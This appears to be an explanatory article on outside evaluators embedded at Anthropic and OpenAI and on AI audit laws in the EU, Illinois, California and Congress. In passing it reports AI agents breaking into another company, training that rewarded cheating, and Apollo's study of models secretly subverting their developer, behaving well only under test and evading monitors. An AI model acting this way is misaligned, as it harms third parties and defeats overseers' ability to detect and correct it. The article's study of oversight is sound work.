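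Anthropic's reply does not rule out that some discussions were as Reuters described, and OpenAI's does not rule out that it wanted to approve parts of a report. The terms of the monitoring exercise whose results METR and Redwood announced on 22 October did not let the researchers independently disclose redactions. OpenAI had presumably agreed to those terms months before, but the description of its standard practice at the end of its reply was still wrong for that report, the next to appear.

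Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost". In her view, developers who decide which evaluators get access can influence reports without asking to control the text.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a third safety researcher during the talks. CNBC reported that the company says it fired them over their handling of sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak say the reason was their contact with evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

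Balesni has since described his last week at OpenAI, when he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. He also said former colleagues feared that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors, remained committed to embedding them, and would give details within weeks.

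Outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't tell which account is right. Both may be true. If a researcher was fired for sending an evaluator a document that the evaluator needed but nobody had cleared for release, then he broke a rule on sensitive information and was also fired for how he communicated with an evaluator. Which description seems fair would depend on what the document was and whether he could have got permission to send it.

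Whatever the facts were, the uncertainty is a problem for employees who stayed, because they need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator. Anthropic gave its staff a fairly clear rule in October. Outside a few listed categories, they can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An Anthropic engineer accused of saying too much could cite that rule.

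### Accenture at Anthropic

Amodei's essay had named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, but the first one Anthropic announced was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Faculty is to run model evaluations, try to defeat safeguards, and assess whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the plan in September, it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly, and says it does so because the work is important and urgent.

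Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. That partnership would almost certainly rule Accenture out under the conditions in the evaluators' letter. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". He is right, which makes the choice puzzling. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, so it may pass Anthropic's own test of financial independence. But a damaging report from Faculty would make it harder for colleagues in the joint group to sell Claude to their clients.

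However, Accenture can supply far more people than a nonprofit can, and much of the work on its list, such as trying to break safeguards, is useful to Anthropic even if no outsider relies on the results. It is a problem when Anthropic presents such work as independent oversight. A good compromise would be for Faculty to do the testing and someone without a sales partnership to review a sample.

### METR at Anthropic

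On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had a team of six inside the company. The team has company laptops, office space and, according to Anthropic, roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR had not replied to Reuters when the news agency published its story that day.

The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material, or model architecture, meaning the design of the networks Anthropic trains. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other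 projects can't see the team's work.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. These terms clearly improve on those of METR's reviews earlier in 2026, three of which gave Anthropic a veto. METR still takes no money from Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

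No other evaluator has these terms. Anthropic is building a three-tier system, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

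SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. The approval requirement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control. Anthropic justifies the requirement as a way of getting to know new evaluators, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio's published rules forbid developers to remove a result because it is unfavourable, but a company with a right of approval can block a whole report without giving a reason. Anthropic perhaps has the best reason to check a text before anyone else reads it when the subject is biological weapons, but redactions would remove dangerous details without giving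 it power over the findings.

#### Whether six people are enough

Global Security Mag collected mostly positive reactions from security practitioners. John Strand, who owns a security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. But Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that evaluators with an employee's access would also have an employee's load of documents to read, and would spend most of their time keeping up. He expects them to make real discoveries in the areas they reach but miss whatever is outside those areas.

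Krell also thinks Anthropic's favourite comparison, between embedded evaluators and the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, weakens its case. Bank examiners work in teams, rotate, and follow procedures that regulators have developed over decades. One could add that a regulator sends its examiners whether or not the bank wants them, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

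Krell seems right about what six people can certify, but they can still find problems. If METR's team found that Anthropic had skipped a safety test before a launch, the finding would be just as good as one from a team of 60. But if the team publishes nothing alarming for a year, readers should be careful about taking comfort from that, because the team may have been examining other things. METR could help by publishing a list of what it examined and, more importantly, what it didn't get to.

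More evaluators would be better, but METR has a small staff. The team at Anthropic is already more than a tenth of METR's full-time employees. If METR also sent teams of six to Google, Meta and xAI, roughly half its staff would be working in other companies' offices.

#### A first look at deep access

METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research came from a project that had been running for a few months, since before the October announcement, but it gives some idea of what deep access can produce. As Mowshowitz summarises it, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that more than half of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

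The last of these conclusions is probably the most important for predicting what happens next, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. Outside economists and engineers therefore can't check whether METR overlooked a bottleneck. The October terms allow METR to say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and a redaction like this one would be a good occasion to do so.

### OpenAI's four agreements

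On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls the first phase of embedded evaluations. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. These may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. OpenAI wants the results to complement its own safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of the agreements and quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

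#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, which OpenAI calls subversion, and whether anyone would notice. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
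4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

The third claim, about internal use, depends heavily on the fourth, about detection. If OpenAI's monitors would miss a model's plan to disable a safeguard, finding no such plans in six months of logs is very weak evidence that there were none. The second claim has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining questions.

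OpenAI may redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves.

A separate rule covers what employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If the logs are ambiguous, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and say that this limits its conclusion about monitoring, but readers probably wouldn't learn what OpenAI declined to confirm.

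The rule is reasonable, because engineers sometimes misremember and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip. But it also means an employee's account goes back to the employer for confirmation, and in a small team OpenAI might quickly work out who had talked. Some employees will have considered that risk after the dismissals.

#### METR

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which can include cheating. METR will be able to sample versions of the model saved during the run, records of its attempts at tasks, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring than the summer's, but have not settled its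 scope.

This fills what may have been the largest gap in the Hugging Face investigation. In August METR had no access to training data and could not check OpenAI's explanation that training had reinforced complex cheating. It can now examine how such behaviour develops, at least in one run.

#### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models are aligned after the later stages of training. It will look at how good the tests are and what they miss. It may not publicly disclose results from models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information about how test results affect release decisions.

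Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and its researchers will use its own software to study the internals of OpenAI's models during training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. Turning down that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a project whose main purpose is to help the developer improve its training is closer to consulting than to third-party assessment.

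| Arrangement | Payer | Length and team | Access | Who chooses interviewees | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Part of a five-year investment plan | More limited than METR's in October | Unclear | More limited rights than METR's in October |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Meant to be permanent; six people | Roughly that of internal risk teams, without customer data, legal material or architecture | Staff may talk to the team as to a colleague | No veto; redaction in narrow categories, which METR can criticise publicly |
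| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear; Apollo normally charges a fee | Four months; six people | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records | OpenAI | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | First phase; length unclear | Models and records from one training run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | OpenAI approves them in advance | Nothing public about internal-only models |
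| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Internal models and systems | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

### Do OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise?

The agreements drew immediate criticism. The three dismissed researchers see them as a retreat from what Altman promised. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this much voluntarily and thinks it chose good evaluators, but he says their access is nothing like an employee's. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, considers the collaborations reasonable in themselves but METR's project extremely narrow. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what outsiders examine.

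Altman made his promise in reply to Amodei, who had described ongoing access comparable to that of a company's own risk teams. The promise was only a sentence or two, so its meaning is open to some argument, but by Amodei's standard the agreements are too short. Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks, and neither can verify what OpenAI does afterward.

They also give less access. According to Mowshowitz, the assessors can't use Slack, the messaging program where technology companies hold much of their real discussion, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Approving team members is sensible if it means background checks, but it would be more suspect if Apollo hired one of the dismissed researchers and OpenAI kept him off the project.

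The choice of interviewees matters more. Suppose 60 people worked on a training run and three of them know that somebody skipped a required check. An evaluator who picks ten people at random has about a 43% chance of talking to at least one of the three. If OpenAI picks the ten and wants the matter kept quiet, the chance is zero. Even an honest manager would probably suggest the colleagues who know the official procedure best and explain it well, and they may be the least likely to know that a check was skipped.

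OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's project is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". That proposal, which METR made in October, envisages a broad survey of misalignment. Mother Jones reports that it would ideally let outside researchers use a developer's code and infrastructure, including the software for training models and running simulations, much as staff working on the same problems could. OpenAI lists source code among the things assessors may receive. But METR's first project concerns a single run, and a model that behaves well in that run might cheat in another. If the project can cover only one run, the largest is probably the right one to start with.

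Amodei's first task for the evaluators was to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four projects does this, which is the most serious shortfall. Apollo may learn that training rewarded deception, and Transluce may learn that a test is bad, but nobody is assigned to find out whether OpenAI ran the tests it said it would run or held back a model when its own policy required it to. Outsiders had a particular interest in those questions after OpenAI's agents broke into another company that summer.

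OpenAI's publication terms are much closer to Anthropic's. Apollo's terms resemble METR's at Anthropic: the company can redact information but can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable, and the evaluator can tell readers how the redactions affected the report. Apollo can also say which questions it couldn't assess, which is valuable if it does so plainly. A statement such as "OpenAI chose the eleven people we interviewed" is more informative than a general remark about limitations. Transluce's terms are worse because it can't publish results about the internal models, which are the ones the public knows least about.

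OpenAI defends the arrangement partly by saying that this is only a first phase and that nobody has yet standardised such arrangements. It says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Mother Jones reports that the terms in Apollo's announcement let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These reasons are genuine, since a model's weights would be extremely valuable to a thief and METR now has people working with two fierce competitors.

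Security explains why evaluators should work on company laptops and why some documents should stay closed to people who also visit Anthropic. It doesn't explain why OpenAI should pick the interviewees, or why the projects should end after a few weeks unless each extra month brings much more risk of a leak. Anthropic has the same kinds of secrets to protect from the same competitors, and it dealt with the risk by closing off a few categories of information and separating the embedded team from the rest of METR.

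OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. He also notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy, and being able to cite it gives OpenAI less need to discuss what Altman wrote two weeks earlier.

Anthropic has kept its promise better, but not completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restates the first step as "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" and says that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. That description fits METR's team, except that the team's access excludes model architecture. It does not yet fit SecureBio or Faculty. Amodei also writes that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry, but the accord doesn't mention access.

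Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators everything it promised. He blames concerns about intellectual property more than bad faith. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets, and protecting them from evaluators in its office is expensive and annoying. If that is the main reason, OpenAI's terms should improve as it gets used to having evaluators around. The follow-on work with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early test, as will the scope OpenAI and METR agree on for the next assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

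## Laws that decide who may audit

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily and could ask them to leave. The law required the polluting plants in Gujarat to admit an auditor. A statute can require the same of AI developers, so that they must still give access after an unflattering report. It can also define independence, which developers and evaluators otherwise settle by contract. How much a law changes depends on whether it requires anyone to hire an outside auditor, who qualifies, what the auditor may see and who gets the results.

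### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does little more than recommend outside evaluators, but the code of practice that most of the leading Western developers have signed goes beyond a recommendation.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the company that provides such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, but doesn't say who should do the testing. The Act mentions external testing only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties, and that recital allows either internal or external testing.

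The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

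A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception seems easier to abuse, because the company makes the comparison itself and most releases are modest updates.

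Under the Code, evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and the company must not control their conclusions. They also need relevant expertise and good information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days with GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the figure is a guide and other evaluators may have had longer. The results go into a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets a summary at most.

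Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for testing it in good faith. These promises are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

A signatory that ignores all this loses its easiest way to prove compliance, but doesn't automatically break the Act. Meta must show that it complies in some other way, which need not involve outsiders. Only the Commission has a binding right to demand access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

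### Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

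Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that it has complied with these and related duties.

For the auditor to count as independent, neither it nor the developer may have a "financial interest in the other party", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent to do the audit and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

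The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The list of examples doesn't mention staff interviews or the models themselves, so a developer could argue that it owes the auditor only documents. The developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking.

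The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If these officials ask to see the report itself, the developer may still redact it. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, but the Act gives the auditor no right to comment on the redactions. METR's contract with Anthropic is better on this point, because it lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

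If a developer's framework promises a hacking test before every release and the company skips one, the auditor would find no record of the test and report a material deviation. Unless the developer can justify redacting that finding, the attorney general would read it and could sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million if the developer has violated the Act before. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine. But no evaluator had this kind of backing before. When METR told readers in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, the review did not have to go to any official, and no official could impose a penalty.

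The Act doesn't let the auditor stop a release. Its main whistleblower section protects employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. The Act also amends the state's general whistleblower law. After the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed three researchers, an employee might reasonably want auditors on the list.

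### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says in a statement that it establishes "independent, third-party evaluations" of AI and that the framework is voluntary. The law doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

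Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions without that company's control. This is very close to the European wording, but SB 813 deals with money separately, allowing an organisation to charge market rates if its fee doesn't depend on the findings.

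The law gives these organisations no right to see anything, so access still depends on a contract. It also doesn't specify who receives an assessment. Each organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature about its methods and changes in its funding. These reports are useful disclosure, but they don't show whether a given model is safe. Developers do have one reason to take part, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

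According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission and two levels of standards, a legal minimum and a more demanding one. The legislature dropped both the commission and the two levels.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register. The law's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This could include checking whether a large developer follows its published safety framework, since California law requires it to, but wouldn't normally include testing whether a model can hack. METR may therefore have to register for some of its work at Anthropic, even though no law requires Anthropic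 to let METR do that work.

AB 1405 has the most detailed independence test of these laws. Auditors may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable fee alone doesn't disqualify them. They may not audit their own work, or seek a job with the company during the audit. A former employee must wait 12 months before auditing an area they had material responsibility for.

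Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law omits this, so an auditor can apply for a job there immediately after signing a favourable report. The legislature kept the less useful of the two waiting periods, because the hope of a future job is the harder bias to manage.

A licensed accounting firm that follows its own profession's rules automatically meets the standards for both independence and reports. Other auditors must tell the company what they could not assess and where they lacked access or evidence, but the law requires them to give their report only to the company that hired them. The state is a modest version of the overseer that some people want for evaluators. It can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but it cannot make a developer give an auditor access.

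### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closest to treating evaluators as public inspectors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The audit requirement copies much of the Illinois law, including the ban on financial interests and the developer's right to redact, but improves on it by explicitly giving auditors access to staff and systems. To count as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million.

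Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. It would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften the text before an official saw it unless the organisation showed it a draft. The organisation would also report any material limit on its access, and security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored".

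To get a licence, an organisation would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is a much broader test than the one in the state laws, which covers only ties to the company under audit. Regulators would set the detailed rules, including those on disclosing funding and checking the ties of staff and leaders.

An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a strong reason not to understate the risks to please its client, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness so that it can later point to the right one. Officials may then struggle to tell which of 80 warnings is serious.

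The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. An online critique, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the Illinois law among those the bill would override. The critique also warns that the ban on state laws does not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal audits, states would still be unable to require their own.

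On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. He may have meant a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, since the details in the article seem to come from it. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a new version would probably look more like Trahan's revision.

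### Would METR or a consultancy qualify?

METR takes no fee, but it receives free computing credits and has personal ties to developers. The hypothetical consultancy introduced earlier charges a fixed fee and, for this comparison, has no other business with the developer. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic. Several of the answers below are guesses, because regulators haven't written the criteria and no court has interpreted the laws.

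| Independence test | METR | Fixed-fee consultancy | Accenture, for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: no financial, operational or management dependence | Probably yes | Yes, unless the developer supplies much of its income | Probably yes, because of its size |
| Illinois SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit: no financial interest | Probably yes | Yes | Unclear |
| California SB 813: no operational or management dependence, and finances that don't affect judgement | Probably yes | Yes | Doubtful |
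| California AB 1405: no relationship likely to impair independence | Probably, if it manages the credits and personal ties | Yes | Probably no |
| FRONTIER Act licence: independence from the whole industry | Uncertain | Probably yes | Probably no |

Whether Accenture may audit in Illinois depends on what "financial interest" means. Its sales partnership would disqualify it if the term includes profiting from the other company's success, but not if it means only owning shares. Illinois should settle the definition before 2028, because large consultancies are among the few firms with enough staff for annual audits, and many of them will want to sell AI products too.

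Under AB 1405, a lawyer could cite METR's own disclosures about its relationships with developers against it. The law would also bar METR's recent hires from Anthropic from auditing their old work, a rule METR could easily follow. METR would find the FRONTIER Act's industry-wide test harder to meet because its founder and several colleagues came from developers, though regulators might decide that past employment matters less than current income.

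The fixed-fee consultancy does at least as well as METR in every row. Contrary to the idea in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a contract doesn't disqualify a third party under any of these laws, and all of them allow fees that don't depend on the outcome. But in Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor every year, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, so it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

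Besides being independent, an Illinois auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but METR's experience is in testing models and criticising arguments. The consultancy may know those standards but lack experience in testing models. The Act lets auditors contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm could sign the audit and pay METR or Apollo to examine the difficult parts. METR might well refuse, since the money would ultimately come from a developer.

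### Objections

Business groups say the laws have come before the auditing profession is established. The Business Software Alliance told the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in 2025 that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because auditors lack objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to poor audits and distrust.

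The wording of AB 1405 partly supports this objection, because it tells auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Supporters reply that the state can help create them. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, argued that California could set the goals and leave accredited experts to verify whether AI systems meet them. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to financial audits, telling the hearing that businesses would not work without audited accounts.

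The comparison is a little generous, since accountants already agree on their methods. But AI auditing could take a long time to mature if nobody has to hire auditors, and Illinois's 2028 start date gives firms a reason to train people now. The FRONTIER Act would delay its second check until a year after the government licensed an organisation with the capacity to take on a client, and the EU Code excuses companies that searched for an evaluator and found none. Illinois has no such exception, so if there are too few good auditors in 2028, developers there will have to hire mediocre ones.

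A more serious worry is that audits may become box-ticking. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised in a framework it wrote itself. If the developer promised only "appropriate testing", almost any test will do. METR asked whether Anthropic's staff survey about automated research supported the company's conclusion, but an auditor checking compliance might have confirmed only that Anthropic had done an assessment.

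Defenders of the Illinois Act can reply that it lists ten subjects a framework must cover, forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires the auditor to assess internal controls in detail. Compliance is also worth checking, since none of the four projects OpenAI agreed to in November examines whether the company follows its own safety policy, and an Illinois auditor would have to. The best arrangement would combine this compliance audit with a separate judgement of whether the policy is any good, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for the biggest companies.

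Some critics are suspicious because developers support laws that regulate them. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025, and Illinois largely followed that law but added audits. A big company might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or a certificate to show customers. The first motive doesn't fit these laws very well, because Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit and the federal bill exempts those that have spent less than $1 billion. The industry isn't united either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the wider draft behind the FRONTIER Act.

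A developer's support for overriding state laws deserves more suspicion, because a weak federal audit could replace a stronger state one. On a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said the aim is a consistent national standard and that overriding the states is not a goal in itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If developers want a single national rule, as Schruers says, they should be able to accept Butler's version, with audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.
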